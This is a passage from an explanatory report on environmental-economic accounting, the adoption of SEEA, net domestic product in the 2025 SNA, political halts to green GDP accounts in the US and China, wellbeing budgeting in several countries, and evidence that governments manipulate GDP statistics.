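| 8 to 11 | Money values for ecosystem services and assets, and their links to the national accounts | Internationally recognised statistical principles and recommendations |
| 12 to 14 | Applications and extensions | Part of the book, but not of the standard |

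The Commission removed the word "Experimental" from the title and kept all the chapters in one document. It told UNCEEA to explain the chapters' different status in the introduction and in each chapter, and to promptly resolve the outstanding problems with valuation. The principles in chapters 8 to 11 are for "countries that are undertaking valuation", so a country that publishes only hectares, tonnes and visits can follow the standard completely. Countries that want money values can cite an internationally recognised method, but the Commission did not ask every country to use it.

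The compromise let the physical accounts go ahead without agreement on prices. Because the chapters that became a standard do not put a price on nature, the standard could not by itself change any monetary total. IISD nevertheless called the system a "Beyond GDP framework" and quoted the UN's chief economist, Elliott Harris, as saying that people had treated nature "as if it were free".

Being a standard does not make the accounts compulsory. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023), made up of the five international organisations that maintain the SNA, avoids the word "mandatory" because nobody can enforce its recommendations. In the SNA, "standard" tables are recommended for every country, and "supplementary" tables are for countries that are able and willing to do more.

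But other bodies can build obligations on a standard. An EU law has required accounts of air emissions, material flows and environmental taxes since 2013, and three more accounts since 2017. The global biodiversity agreement of 2022 bases two of its headline indicators, the extent of natural ecosystems and the services they provide, on the ecosystem accounts.

### Ninety-eight countries, with about four staff each

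The number of countries compiling SEEA accounts rose from 54 in 2014 to 89 in 2020 and 98 in 2025, according to UNCEEA's *Results of the 2025 Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics* (2026). That is an increase of nearly six countries a year until 2020 and fewer than two a year since.

A country counts if it has compiled any part of any SEEA account in the past five years, even if it has not published the result. In 2025, a single unpublished table of energy use from 2021 would have been enough. Countries can also drop out, because the five-year window moves forward each year. UNSD's *Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics 2023* (2024) gives this as the reason the total fell from 92 to 90 between 2022 and 2023.

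Stricter tests give much lower figures.

| Countries that | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled any SEEA account in the past five years | 90 | 98 |
| Publish at least one account regularly | 66 | 71 |
| Compiled a core ecosystem account | 35 | 49 |
| Compiled ecosystem services in physical units | 21 | 34 |
| Compiled ecosystem services in money | 14 | 18 |
| Compiled ecosystem assets in money | 7 | 10 |

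Core ecosystem accounts cover the extent and condition of ecosystems, the services they provide and their value as assets. These accounts are spreading fastest, from 20 countries in 2020 to 49 in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, 13 more countries compiled accounts of ecosystem services in physical units, but only four more did so in money. This fits the argument that physical accounts are easier to produce. The 2021 compromise may also have contributed, since it made the physical accounts a standard and the money values optional.

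The Commission's target was for at least 60 countries to have "ongoing, well-resourced programmes" of ecosystem accounting by 2025. Even if every country with a core ecosystem account qualified, the total would fall 11 short. Many would not qualify, because one account in five years is hardly an ongoing programme, and the 2023 survey allowed accounts that covered only part of a country.

Regular publication is concentrated in rich regions. In Europe and Northern America, 38 of the 39 countries that compile accounts publish at least one on a regular schedule, compared with 6 of 19 in Africa. EU law explains some of the difference. Coverage also varies widely by subject. In 2025, 68 countries compiled energy accounts and 53 compiled air emissions accounts, but only 39 compiled water accounts and 16 waste accounts. Five more countries had reported waste accounts in 2023, so some of this work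 has lapsed even as the overall total has grown.

Countries that compile the accounts have few staff to do it. They averaged just over four full-time equivalents each in 2023, up from 3.7 in 2020. The average was 5.6 in Europe and Northern America and 2.9 in Latin America and the Caribbean. These staff may have to cover subjects as different as energy and wetlands. UNSD attributes the slow growth after 2020 partly to the pandemic, which left statistical offices with fewer resources to start new accounts and maintain existing ones.

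More than half of the countries that answered the 2023 survey had received technical assistance in the previous five years. Of the 62 without accounts, 48 said they planned to start, yet the number of countries with accounts has risen by only eight since then. The organisations that provide this assistance are now short of resources. In February 2026 UNCEEA's bureau discussed staffing and budget problems at the UN, especially in its regional commissions. Contact with the officials who report on the accounts in each country had slowed, and the bureau planned to resume it when conditions improved.

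The figures on staff date from 2023 because the shorter surveys of 2024 and 2025 covered only which accounts countries compile. The next full survey, due in 2026, covers institutions, assistance and how countries use the accounts. UNCEEA published the results of the last few surveys for the Commission's annual session, and the next session starts on 23 February 2027.

### Growth in NDP as the preferred measure

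The SNA moved towards a corrected total while the SEEA was moving away from one. Its 2025 edition deducts depletion from NDP and makes NDP growth, adjusted for price changes, the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth". The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts added that this would not replace GDP growth and that statisticians should use the two side by side.

The new NDP partly returns to the approach of the 1993 handbook. The country in the earlier example had a GDP of 100, wear of 15 and depletion of 8. If pollution also affected that country, it might cause degradation of 5.

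| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NDP in the 2008 SNA | 100 − 15 | 85 |
| NDP in the 2025 SNA | 100 − 15 − 8 | 77 |
| Adjusted NDP in the 1993 SEEA handbook | 100 − 15 − 8 − 5 | 72 |

Bartelmus's complaint about pollution therefore still applies. But depletion is now part of a main total in the SNA, which has far more users than the SEEA. The 2025 edition also keeps the old measure under the name "domestic product, net of consumption of fixed capital". A country without estimates of depletion can publish that figure, but should not call it NDP.

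The word "conceptually" lets statistical offices go on accepting that NDP is the better concept while putting GDP at the top of every press release. The United Nations was also cautious in its resolution of June 2025, which recommends only that member states "consider" the 2025 SNA as the international standard for their national accounts.

The target for implementing the new rules is 2029 to 2030. Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, expect EU countries to start publishing on the new basis in 2029, and stress that the timetable depends on adequate funding. They suggest that countries make the change during one of the large revisions most carry out every few years. Statisticians should also recalculate earlier years, so that a change of method does not look like a change in growth. Some countries still need to adopt the 2008 rules first.

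By March 2026 preparations were under way, but countries were asking for more help. The UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) acknowledges shortages of money and skilled staff, and calls for practical guidance and timely translations. At that session, Kyrgyzstan asked what had happened to a promised guidebook for implementing the rules, according to the UN's transcript.

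The Commission also welcomed a forthcoming questionnaire on how closely countries follow the new SNA. It should show what statistical offices produce, but not whether anyone relies on NDP. Better evidence of reliance would be finance ministries, central banks and the IMF forecasting growth in NDP as well as GDP, or a new loan agreement or budget rule that refers to NDP. Users are more likely to adopt NDP if it is published on the same day as GDP, because depletion figures that arrive a year later will be of little use to anyone setting interest rates.

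The clearest test of the new preference for NDP would be a year in which a country's GDP grows while its NDP shrinks, as can happen when it pumps oil faster. If opposition politicians, lenders and journalists ask the finance minister to explain the fall, NDP will have begun to influence how people judge the economy. If they mention only the rise in GDP, the new preference will have changed little beyond the rulebook.

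## When governments stop the new accounts

An environmental account needs money and staff every year, and a government can stop providing them. The US Congress did so in 1994, within months after the first official figures were published. China's government shelved its "green GDP" in 2007 after publishing a single report. Both projects had technical weaknesses and both threatened to embarrass people with influence, so it is not obvious which reason mattered more.

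### The American accounts of 1994

Environmental accounting had support from both parties at first. The National Research Council's *Overall Appraisal of Environmental Accounting in the United States* traces it to the Ford administration, whose commerce secretary wanted to track spending on pollution control. The Carter administration developed the idea, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush's economic advisers recommended expanding it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis began intensive work on it in 1992. On Earth Day 1993, President Clinton promised "Green GDP" measures that would bring changes in nature "into the calculations of national income and wealth".

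The Bureau's own, more modest plan was to start with minerals, go on to timber, fish and water, and only then attempt assets without a market, such as clean air. All the results would go into satellite accounts, so GDP would not change. In April 1994 the Bureau published the framework and the mineral accounts.

That same month, two members of Congress from coal states challenged the department's staff at a House Appropriations Committee hearing. According to The Atlantic's *If the GDP Is Up, Why Is America Down?* (1995), Alan Mollohan of West Virginia objected that if the accounts covered coal depletion and air pollution, somebody would say "that the coal industry isn't contributing anything to the country".

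The figures the Bureau had just published did not support that conclusion. A table reprinted in the National Research Council's *Accounting for Renewable and Environmental Resources* (2000) values American coal reserves at between $141 billion and $208 billion at the start of 1987. Mining used up $5.4 billion to $7.6 billion of this during the year, and additions to reserves replaced all but about $1 billion. Air pollution was a bigger threat to coal's reputation, but the Bureau did not plan to include it until the third phase, so Mollohan was objecting mainly to what later accounts might show.

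The committee's written reasons did not mention coal. In its report on the spending bill for fiscal 1995, which the National Research Council quotes, the committee accepted that the measurements might have value. But it doubted that the department had dealt adequately with "appropriate methodology and proposed applications of the data", and it expected work to stop until an independent body had examined both. Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 997* lists Mollohan as the bill's sponsor. The House approved the final version by 322 votes to 98, but the bill funded three departments, so the vote doesn't show what members thought of environmental accounts.

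Later accounts blame the coal industry more directly. Joseph Stiglitz, then one of Clinton's economic advisers, supported the project, and Sorid's (2009) profile of him in *Timely Measures* reports that "Big Coal lobbied hard" and the plan died. Everett Ehrlich, a former under secretary at the Commerce Department, said in E Magazine's *Real Wealth* that Congress had made thinking about green GDP "a thought crime". Both men had served in the administration that lost the argument, and the Atlantic article promoted a rival to GDP, the Genuine Progress Indicator. Resources for the Future, a research institute, wrote that the reasons for the opposition had "never been made entirely clear". There is good evidence that a well-placed congressman feared for coal's reputation, but much less about what the industry itself did.

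### What Congress did with the answer

The independent body was a National Research Council panel chaired by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In 1999 it reported that the Bureau's methods were generally accepted and its measures "sound and objective", and recommended that Congress authorise and fund the Bureau to resume the work. It also wanted the Bureau to be more ambitious. The Bureau had started with minerals, where the data were good, but the panel expected clean air to be the most important part of any environmental account.

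The National Research Council panel estimated that a small programme would cost about $1.5 million a year, and a full set of accounts about $10 million a year for a decade or more. It agreed with the Bureau that the new figures belonged in satellite accounts, and insisted that they should not take resources from GDP and the other core accounts.

The work did not resume after the review, which suggests that doubts about method were not the main obstacle. Until the end of fiscal 2002, three budget years after the review, congressional committees kept telling the Bureau not to pursue it. This comes from *Measuring Our Nation's Natural Resources and Environmental Sustainability* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A second academy panel endorsed the accounts in 2005. By October 2007 Congress had provided no money, and the Bureau's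 officials would join a new effort only if Congress supported it.

Technical doubt could therefore explain the original suspension, but not its length. Hostility to the project explains the length better, although indifference may have been enough once the prohibition ended. The government also suspended an older series, on pollution control spending, in 1995, but because of budget cuts. The Bureau had reported that spending since 1972, and the panel expected the data to be among the most precise in any environmental account.

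### China's green GDP

The official *China EEA Report 2004* records that China's State Environmental Protection Administration and National Bureau of Statistics launched their project in March 2004. They ran pilots in ten provinces and municipalities. Senior leaders backed the project, according to the analyst Stephen Green. The first results came out in September 2006, and *GDP takes on a green hue in new figures* (Sun, 2006) reported two totals for 2004.

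| Measure | Billion yuan | Reported share of GDP | GDP implied by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses caused by pollution | 511.8 | 3.05% | 16.8 trillion yuan |
| Estimated cost of treating pollution | 287.4 | 1.8% | 16.0 trillion yuan |

The well-known figure of 3 per cent is the first of these. The last column shows that the two percentages cannot refer to the same GDP. The statisticians probably compared the losses with the sum of the provinces' GDP figures, which was higher than the national total. The losses were 3.2 per cent of a GDP of 16 trillion yuan, so "about 3 per cent" is a fair summary for either GDP figure.

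It was also a low estimate. Wang Jinnan, who led the technical work, told China Daily (2006) that the results covered only pollution, and that even for pollution the team lacked figures for groundwater, soil and indoor air. The total therefore left out the depletion of resources, which a full green GDP would subtract. Radio Free Asia (2006) reported that outside experts thought the true cost was far higher, and that the figure appeared to contradict an official estimate from June. Dialogue Earth's *Environmental costs "offset Chinese economic growth"* reports that Shi Mingjun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences later put environmental costs for 2005 at 13.9 per cent of output. The two estimates cover different years and probably different kinds of damage, but a government that wanted to wait could use the gap between them as an excuse.

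The environment agency did not want to wait, and China Daily's *Green GDP to be expanded nationally* (2007) described plans that January to widen coverage, including to pollution from transport. Six months later the authorities had "indefinitely postponed" the report for 2005. It showed higher losses than the 2004 report, according to Reuters' *Green GDP report "indefinitely postponed"* (2007), and would have given a figure for every province. Officials' promotions could depend on growth in their provinces, so the provincial figures would have been awkward for many of them.

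Local governments were the main objectors. The chief engineer of a Chinese environmental planning institute told China Economic Review that some of them disputed the calculations. A professor who had worked on the figures and asked not to be named suggested the problem was that some provinces would show negative growth.

That fear may have come from confusing levels with growth rates. Suppose a province's output rises from 100 to 110 while pollution costs it 12 per cent of output in both years. Output after losses rises from 88 to 96.8, which is still growth of 10 per cent. Subtracting the 12 per cent loss from the 10 per cent growth rate gives −2 per cent, but this mixes a share of output with a rate of change. Adjusted output would shrink only if losses rose from 12 to more than 22 in a single year. Any province judged by that subtraction had a legitimate complaint about the method, as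 well as a selfish one.

Pollution that crosses provincial borders was a harder problem. The Huai River carries pollution from Henan into Anhui, and International Business Times quoted an Anhui statistician as saying that Henan was very reluctant to count Anhui's losses in its own green GDP. If neither province counts them, the national total for losses is too low. If the statisticians count them against Anhui, its government takes the blame for factories it cannot regulate. Hainan, an island, did not have this problem and continued to calculate its own green GDP.

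Politics still explains the Chinese halt better than technical doubt does. Disputes over how to divide losses between provinces were a reason to withhold the provincial figures, but not the national total. The government had already withheld the provincial figures for 2004 after pressure from local officials, according to Probe International (2011). It had published the first report despite its acknowledged gaps, then shelved the project even though later reports were supposed to fill some of them. The evidence comes largely from press reports and an anonymous source, so it is unclear who made the decision, but the press reports agree on where the pressure came from.

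Chinese researchers later developed a measure that provokes less opposition. Gross ecosystem product, which cities such as Shenzhen now calculate, is the money value of what ecosystems provide in a year, including timber, clean water and flood protection. If a province had a GDP of 100, pollution losses of 10 and ecosystem services worth 60, green GDP would cut its headline figure to 90, while the newer approach would report 100 and 60 side by side. This also gives a poor province with large forests a good result to publicize.

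Gross ecosystem product, however, does not measure the cost of pollution. If a factory's smoke makes people ill but leaves the forests intact, the total may not fall. It can even rise, because statisticians may value a forest's air filtering by the tonnes of pollution it removes, and dirtier air gives it more to remove. Officials find the new measure easier to accept partly because it leaves out much of what they objected to in the old one.

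### The American strategy of 2023

The Biden administration revived the American project. In January 2023, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *National Strategy to Develop Statistics for Environmental-Economic Decisions* set out a plan for official accounts of land, water, minerals, forests and other natural assets. Twenty-seven federal departments, agencies and offices worked on it. The accounts would appear alongside GDP and follow the UN's environmental accounting standards where these were relevant and well developed. New statistics would start as research, then become experimental series and finally regular products.

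The strategy relied on powers that agencies already had, so the administration could begin without persuading Congress. For the same reason, a later administration could let the work lapse. The strategy also cited an executive order on forests and nature that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Reports of what happened next can easily run together three separate things.

| Work | What it was | Position by 2026 | Reason given |
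|---|---|---|---|
| National Nature Assessment | An expert review of nature in the United States | Cancelled in early 2025 | Changes in presidential policy |
| Marine Economy statistics | A satellite account of ocean-related business | "No longer regularly produced" since February 2026 | Budget or resource constraints |
| Natural capital accounts under the 2023 strategy | A planned system of new accounts | Formal status unclear; not on the list of discontinued statistics | None |

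*Trump team junks a major nature study* (Doyle, 2025) reports that the administration ended the nature assessment, a planned 12-chapter study rather than an account, when a draft was only weeks from publication. The decision was political, and the government hardly presented it as anything else. The email announcing it cited Trump's order "Unleashing American Energy".

The Marine Economy account seems more likely to have been cut to save money. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* shows that the Bureau also stopped regularly publishing statistics on small business, the arts, travel and the space economy in the same two months. Some cuts came earlier, under Biden, including that of the digital economy account in July 2024. Even when the budget is tight, the choice of cuts may not be neutral, but this pattern does not suggest a campaign against environmental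 figures in particular.

That list has no entry for natural capital accounts. This is weak evidence that they survive, since an agency would have no reason to list a series that had never become a regular product. Staffing is a better guide to their prospects. The Bureau's staff fell by 21 per cent, from 473 in fiscal 2024 to 374 in July 2026 (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026, *2026 Midyear Update*). It advertised two jobs in June. The president's budget request for 2027 proposes substantial cuts at most statistical agencies. The Bureau has lost a fifth of its staff and still has to publish GDP every quarter, so it is poorly placed to build a new system of accounts, whether or not anyone has formally cancelled the plan.

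### Why a satellite account is easy to stop

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have little. Environmental accounts fit his argument well. A full American system would have cost each resident about four cents a year in 1999. Everyone might have gained a little from better decisions about forests, fisheries or air, but few people would have noticed the gain or traced it to a statistic. Coal producers could see at once that an account of air pollution would make them look bad, and they had representatives on the committee that controlled the Bureau's budget.

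In China, the provincial breakdown showed which provinces stood to lose. Probe International notes that some regions hoped to gain by using the figures to demand larger subsidies. But those subsidies would have required the central government's agreement, while publication would have caused embarrassment immediately.

The new accounts were also easy to stop because hardly anything depended on them. Argentina's investors could go to court in London over GDP in 1993 prices because a contract referred to it. When Congress stopped the mineral accounts, no contract, grant or tax bill depended on them. Because satellite accounts leave GDP alone, they are easier both to launch and to cancel. The EU's environmental accounts are better protected because a law requires member states to supply them, and ending them would mean changing that law. Reformers who expect opposition should therefore try to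 get a new account written into a rule early, even a minor one, rather than wait until every estimate is finished.

### The risk to the core accounts

That advice is risky because early estimates may be bad. Opponents of the new accounts can argue that a statistical office depends on its reputation, and that publishing weak figures will make people doubt its strong ones. Central banks and investors act on GDP within minutes of its release. If the same office publishes a value for clean air that turns out to be little more than a guess, a politician who dislikes the next GDP figure can cite that value to cast doubt on it.

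The American accounts gave this argument some support. In the 1994 table, mineral values varied widely with the method used, and the Bureau had not really estimated some of the other entries. It assumed that the degradation of air in 1987 and investment in restoring it cancelled out, so it entered $27.1 billion for each. The Bureau described such entries as place markers, but the National Research Council called the practice "highly misleading" and would have preferred "n.a.", for not available. Congress also had a reason to ask how the government would use the data, because Clinton had talked in his speech of changing the calculation of national income, while the Bureau was promising to leave it alone.

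Another reason for caution is that economists forecast tax revenue and unemployment from their past relationship with GDP, and frequent changes to the definition would make those forecasts worse. The panel also warned that if the Bureau built comprehensive accounts within its expected budget, it would have to cut other important work. That warning matters more now that the Bureau's staff is so much smaller.

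These are good reasons to keep unproven estimates out of GDP, fund them separately and label them clearly. They are weaker reasons to stop the research, because statisticians improve estimates by producing them, publishing them and answering criticism. Nordhaus makes a related argument for satellite accounts in *The Future of Environmental and Augmented National Accounts*, since they let statisticians test several approaches without changing the core figures. In 1994 Congress could have ordered the same review but let the Bureau keep working, with instructions to leave the entries for air blank in the meantime.

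## Getting new indicators used in budgets and decisions

A new indicator can be published despite opposition and still change nothing, because nobody is obliged to use it. It becomes part of decision-making only if somebody has to consult it at a particular moment, such as when ministers set budget priorities, and a bad result has some consequence.

The political scientist Anders Hayden calls the belief that better numbers will change policy by themselves the "indicators fantasy". He admits to having held it, as does Ronald Colman, who has worked on alternatives to GDP since the 1990s and once assumed that governments made bad decisions largely because they lacked the full story. But ideology, interests and institutional constraints also influence decisions. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia, for example, has a quality-of-life index produced outside government. When Hayden studied the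 province, the office that coordinated the government's priorities had a mandate to report on a different dashboard, which tracked exports, business start-ups and other signs of growth.

Published figures can still have a gradual influence by changing what people regard as success. The Hot or Cool Institute's *We don't want to leave the Beyond GDP agenda to the experts* argues that much of GDP's power comes from how it frames politics, so a rival indicator could have influence without being part of any formula. This is plausible but hard to test, and it gives a finance ministry no reason to act this year.

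### Accounts without a customer

Governments asked for environmental accounts at the 1992 Earth Summit, then left the work to statisticians, who took 20 years to agree on a standard. According to *The accounting push and the policy pull* (Vardon, Burnett and Dovers, 2016), most policy advisers by then knew little about the accounts, and the benefits had "largely been forgotten by those who commissioned the work". The standard's research agenda dealt only with technical questions such as definitions and valuation.

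Vardon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Officials may have thought they could not use the accounts until the technical work was finished. They also tended to see accounts as a way to measure results afterwards, rather than to compare options beforehand. Governments may also have preferred not to have a clear picture, because it would force them into difficult choices, though Vardon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this.

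Its main remedy is to start from a decision, work out which quantities it depends on, and only then design the account. For example, if a council grants planning permission for 20 projects that each drain 2 per cent of a district's wetland, no single assessment would show that 40 per cent has gone, but an account of the whole district would. The paper also proposes a shadow environmental budget, which a government would run alongside the real one until it had filled the gaps in the data.

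Evidence since then is mixed. Edens reported that governments use some of the accounts, but *Amplifying beyond GDP indicator initiatives*, a comparison of eight national cases, describes the use of alternative indicators in core policymaking as limited. Designing for a customer also has a drawback. *Do Beyond GDP indicators initiated by powerful stakeholders have a transformative potential?* points out that an indicator that fits perfectly with how officials already think is unlikely to change their minds.

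### Four ways into a decision

New Zealand, Wales, the United Kingdom and Bhutan have all given indicators of well-being an official role, but at different points in the process.

| Country | Where the indicator enters | What happens if the result is bad | Decision that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Choosing the budget's priorities | Nothing automatic | More money for mental health, though other pressures also favoured it |
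| Wales | Legal duties on public bodies | Advice and public criticism | Possibly the rejection of a motorway in 2019 |
| United Kingdom | Comparing the costs and benefits of a proposal | The proposal looks like worse value | No well-documented case |
| Bhutan | Screening a policy before approval | The proposal goes back for revision | Rejection of World Trade Organization membership in 2008 |

New Zealand's Treasury used a dashboard of indicators covering 12 areas of life and four kinds of capital to help choose five priorities for the 2019 "wellbeing budget". Departments then had to show how their spending bids served those priorities. If the indicators changed any decision, it was most likely the one to give mental health a record sum. But an official inquiry had called for better mental health services the year before, so ministers might have provided the money anyway. Some observers thought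 the priorities as a whole differed little from those of earlier budgets.

A 2020 New Zealand law required the finance minister to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide each budget, and the Treasury to report on wellbeing. The law did not specify which indicators the objectives had to use or what should happen if those indicators got worse. The government that took office in 2023 was therefore able to comply by relabelling its existing aims. Pundit's *Why Wellbeing?* describes how the new finance minister, Nicola Willis, mentioned the requirement "grumpily" in a footnote to her first budget policy statement. In the government's *Budget Policy Statement 2026*, a more productive economy, better public services and balanced books were "also the Government's wellbeing objectives".

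Parliament repealed the requirements on 31 March 2026. Willis argued in the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) that a strong economy and better public services already advance well-being. The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) had recommended repeal because the extra set of priorities was confusing and it was "unclear" whether the requirements had achieved their purpose. The New Zealand Government's disclosure statement for the *Public Finance Amendment Bill* lists no published review or evaluation behind the change, and a Treasury quality panel judged that consultation had been too narrow.

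The repeal took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*. Future governments may still set wellbeing objectives. The same law strengthened the rules on disclosing fiscal risks, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) kept the duty to state objectives for debt, spending and net worth. Writing an indicator into law, as reformers in other countries hope to do, protected it for only six years in New Zealand. As with the American mineral accounts, no payment or outside agreement depended on the indicator.

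Wales went further in 2015 with its Well-being of Future Generations Act, which obliges public bodies to work towards seven goals. The government tracks these goals with national indicators, of which there were originally 46. An independent commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but cannot veto their decisions.

The best-known test of the Act was a proposed motorway around Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion. The commissioner opposed it. A planning inspector recommended approval, but the First Minister rejected the road in 2019, citing its cost and the damage to protected wetlands. The Act gave opponents legal terms in which to make their case, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop the road, and the decision did not depend on any indicator crossing a threshold. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2025 that the Act had influenced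 public bodies but had not produced the system-wide change the government intended.

In the United Kingdom, officials use the indicator later, when they compare the costs and benefits of a specific proposal under the Treasury's rulebook, the Green Book. Guidance from 2021 allows them to count "Wellbys". One Wellby is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The guidance values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

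Suppose a befriending scheme for 1,000 lonely people costs £3 million. For one year, its members rate their lives 0.4 points higher on average than similar people outside the scheme, a gain of 400 Wellbys.

| Value of a Wellby | Total benefit | Benefit per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £4.0 million | £1.33 |
| £13,000 | £5.2 million | £1.73 |
| £16,000 | £6.4 million | £2.13 |

The scheme would fail an appraisal that counted only savings to the health service, perhaps £500,000. If the appraisal includes Wellbys, the scheme passes at every value in the range. But at £13,000 per Wellby it breaks even at an improvement of 0.23 points, so the result depends on accurately measuring a small change in people's answers.

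Supporters of Wellbys argue that people consider everything that matters to them when they rate their lives, and that each person's answer counts equally. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2022) calls the idea that people really weigh everything in this way "a very controversial assumption about our psychology". In early applications in Britain and Canada, using life satisfaction ranked some policies quite differently from conventional appraisal. The method could therefore change a decision, but there is no well-documented British case in which it did.

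Bhutan's policy screening tool comes closest to a veto. Officials score a proposed policy on about two dozen variables, such as health, stress and cultural participation. Each variable gets 1 for a likely harm, 2 for an unknown effect, 3 for no effect and 4 for a likely benefit. A proposal needs revision if its total is lower than that of a policy with no effect on any variable, which would be 69 for 23 variables.

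The scale favours caution, because a harm lowers the score by two points and a benefit raises it by only one. A policy that improved 14 variables, worsened eight and left one unchanged would score 67 and fail, even if the benefits were large and the harms trivial. Most of the planners who applied the tool to World Trade Organization membership in 2008 supported joining beforehand and rejected it afterwards. Hayden considers this arguably the most significant decision anyone has made with such a tool.

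The scores were the planners' judgements, not measurements. The tool probably worked by making them consider effects on culture and family life that a trade ministry would normally ignore. This was also only one decision, made in 2008. Colman recognises its importance but sees little influence of the approach on Bhutan's more recent policies.

### Why higher stakes are not a simple remedy

These cases suggest that attaching stronger consequences to indicators makes them harder to ignore, but also encourages gaming. New Zealand's minister could relabel objectives because nothing happened if an indicator got worse, whereas a low score in Bhutan delayed a policy. Once money or promotion depends on a number, though, people have a reason to improve it by whatever means is easiest, as Goodhart's law predicts.

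GDP provides the best evidence because governments have for decades had strong reasons to raise the figure, either by falsifying it or by producing output that few people want.

### Night-time lights and reported growth

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) uses satellite images of lights at night to look for exaggerated GDP growth. Lights tend to increase as an economy grows, and a government cannot easily fake them. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, with GDP figures from the World Bank and ratings of political freedom from the American organisation Freedom House.

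The test does not assume that lights measure GDP perfectly. It asks whether the same growth in lights goes with more reported growth under authoritarian governments. In simplified form:

reported GDP growth = (a + b × autocracy) × growth in lights

If *b* is zero, a given increase in lights goes with the same reported growth everywhere. Suppose lights grow by 10 per cent in both a democracy and an autocracy, and the democracy reports growth of 3 per cent and the autocracy 4.05 per cent. The autocracy's figure is 35 per cent higher, which is about the size of the gap Martinez found. The method follows each country over time, so it doesn't matter if some countries are always darker than others.

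On this estimate, an autocracy whose economy really grows by 2 per cent a year reports 2.7 per cent. Over 20 years it would report growth of 70 per cent when the true figure was 49 per cent.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, including economic structure, that might make growth in autocracies produce less light. The timing of the gap is better evidence of manipulation. An earlier draft by Martinez reports that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid, all times when a government has more reason to exaggerate. Martinez told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy in an interview that the excess growth is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. It does not appear in international trade, where other countries' records provide a check.

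The 35 per cent figure is less certain than the pattern. *ReGNL* (2022), which uses lights to predict GDP, cites research showing that the relationship between the two varies significantly between regions. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that it can also change with the size of the area studied, and that predictions are worse in the darkest places. Neither paper responds directly to Martinez, and random variation in the relationship would not produce a gap that grows before elections. But if the variation happened to follow political systems, some of the 35 per cent would be measurement error.

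Ho Fai Chan and co-authors found signs that democracies overstate growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1 per cent precedes a rise of 0.5 per cent in voters' support for the government. If so, Martinez's comparison of autocracies with democracies measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate, which is less than their total exaggeration.

### Chinese growth targets

China sets growth targets at each level of government, and officials' careers depend partly on meeting them. If nobody manipulated the results, regions would narrowly miss their targets about as often as they narrowly met them. *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that prefectures narrowly met their targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them, and provinces about four times as often.

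Some of this is false reporting. Fortune (2015) relayed Chinese press reports that officials in the north-east had admitted to inflating GDP, household income and tax revenue. One official said growth now seemed to be collapsing because the earlier figures had been too high. National statisticians adjust local figures downwards, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, concluded from tax records and other data that the adjustments were too small after 2008. They estimated that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate. A version of the paper that also re-estimates construction puts the gap at 1.8 points for 2010 to 2016.

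Much of the rest is real activity that officials arrange to reach the target. Kefan Chen found that companies' output and inventories jump when their city is close to its annual target. The companies' energy use and pollution suggest that much of the extra output is real. Goods that a factory stores count toward GDP even if nobody wants them.

Local governments also borrow and build more when they fall short of their targets. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, found that when a province falls one percentage point short, infrastructure investment rises by about 0.4 per cent of GDP. After 2010, the same shortfall in a city was associated with extra local government debt of 0.76 per cent of GDP. They estimate that over-ambitious targets added debt worth 14 per cent of GDP between 2011 and 2019.

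The targets were hard to escape because each level of government tended to set a higher target than the level above it. Officials also raised targets quickly in good years and lowered them slowly in bad ones. National growth stayed within half a percentage point of its target.

The same study tested whether GDP growth still went with other signs of prosperity.

| Extra growth for each additional point of provincial GDP growth | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
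|---|---|---|
| Revenue of listed companies | 1.77 points | None detectable |
| Retail sales | 0.90 points | None detectable |

In the earlier period, China usually exceeded its targets easily. Once they became hard to reach, observers could no longer learn much from provincial GDP growth about how companies or shoppers were doing. Chang and colleagues cannot prove that the targets caused all of this, since the Chinese economy changed in other ways after the financial crisis. But the timing and the behaviour of regions that missed their targets both fit that explanation.

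### Which new indicators would be easiest to game

Martinez's contrast between trade and public spending suggests testing any replacement by whether someone outside the government's control can check the figure. The table applies this test to several proposed measures, including some from the UN's dashboard, starting with those that look easiest to manipulate.

| Indicator | Cheap way to improve it | Possible check |
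|---|---|---|
| Officials' scores for a policy, as in Bhutan | Score more generously | A second, independent panel |
| Money value of ecosystems | Change the discount rate or the assumed prices | Published data and fixed international assumptions |
| Life satisfaction, loneliness and trust | Influence who answers, when, and how freely | Surveys by an independent body |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Use favourable estimates, or move factories abroad | Fuel records, atmospheric measurements and data on imports |
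| Forest area | Plant fast-growing trees of a single species | Satellites for area, field surveys for condition |

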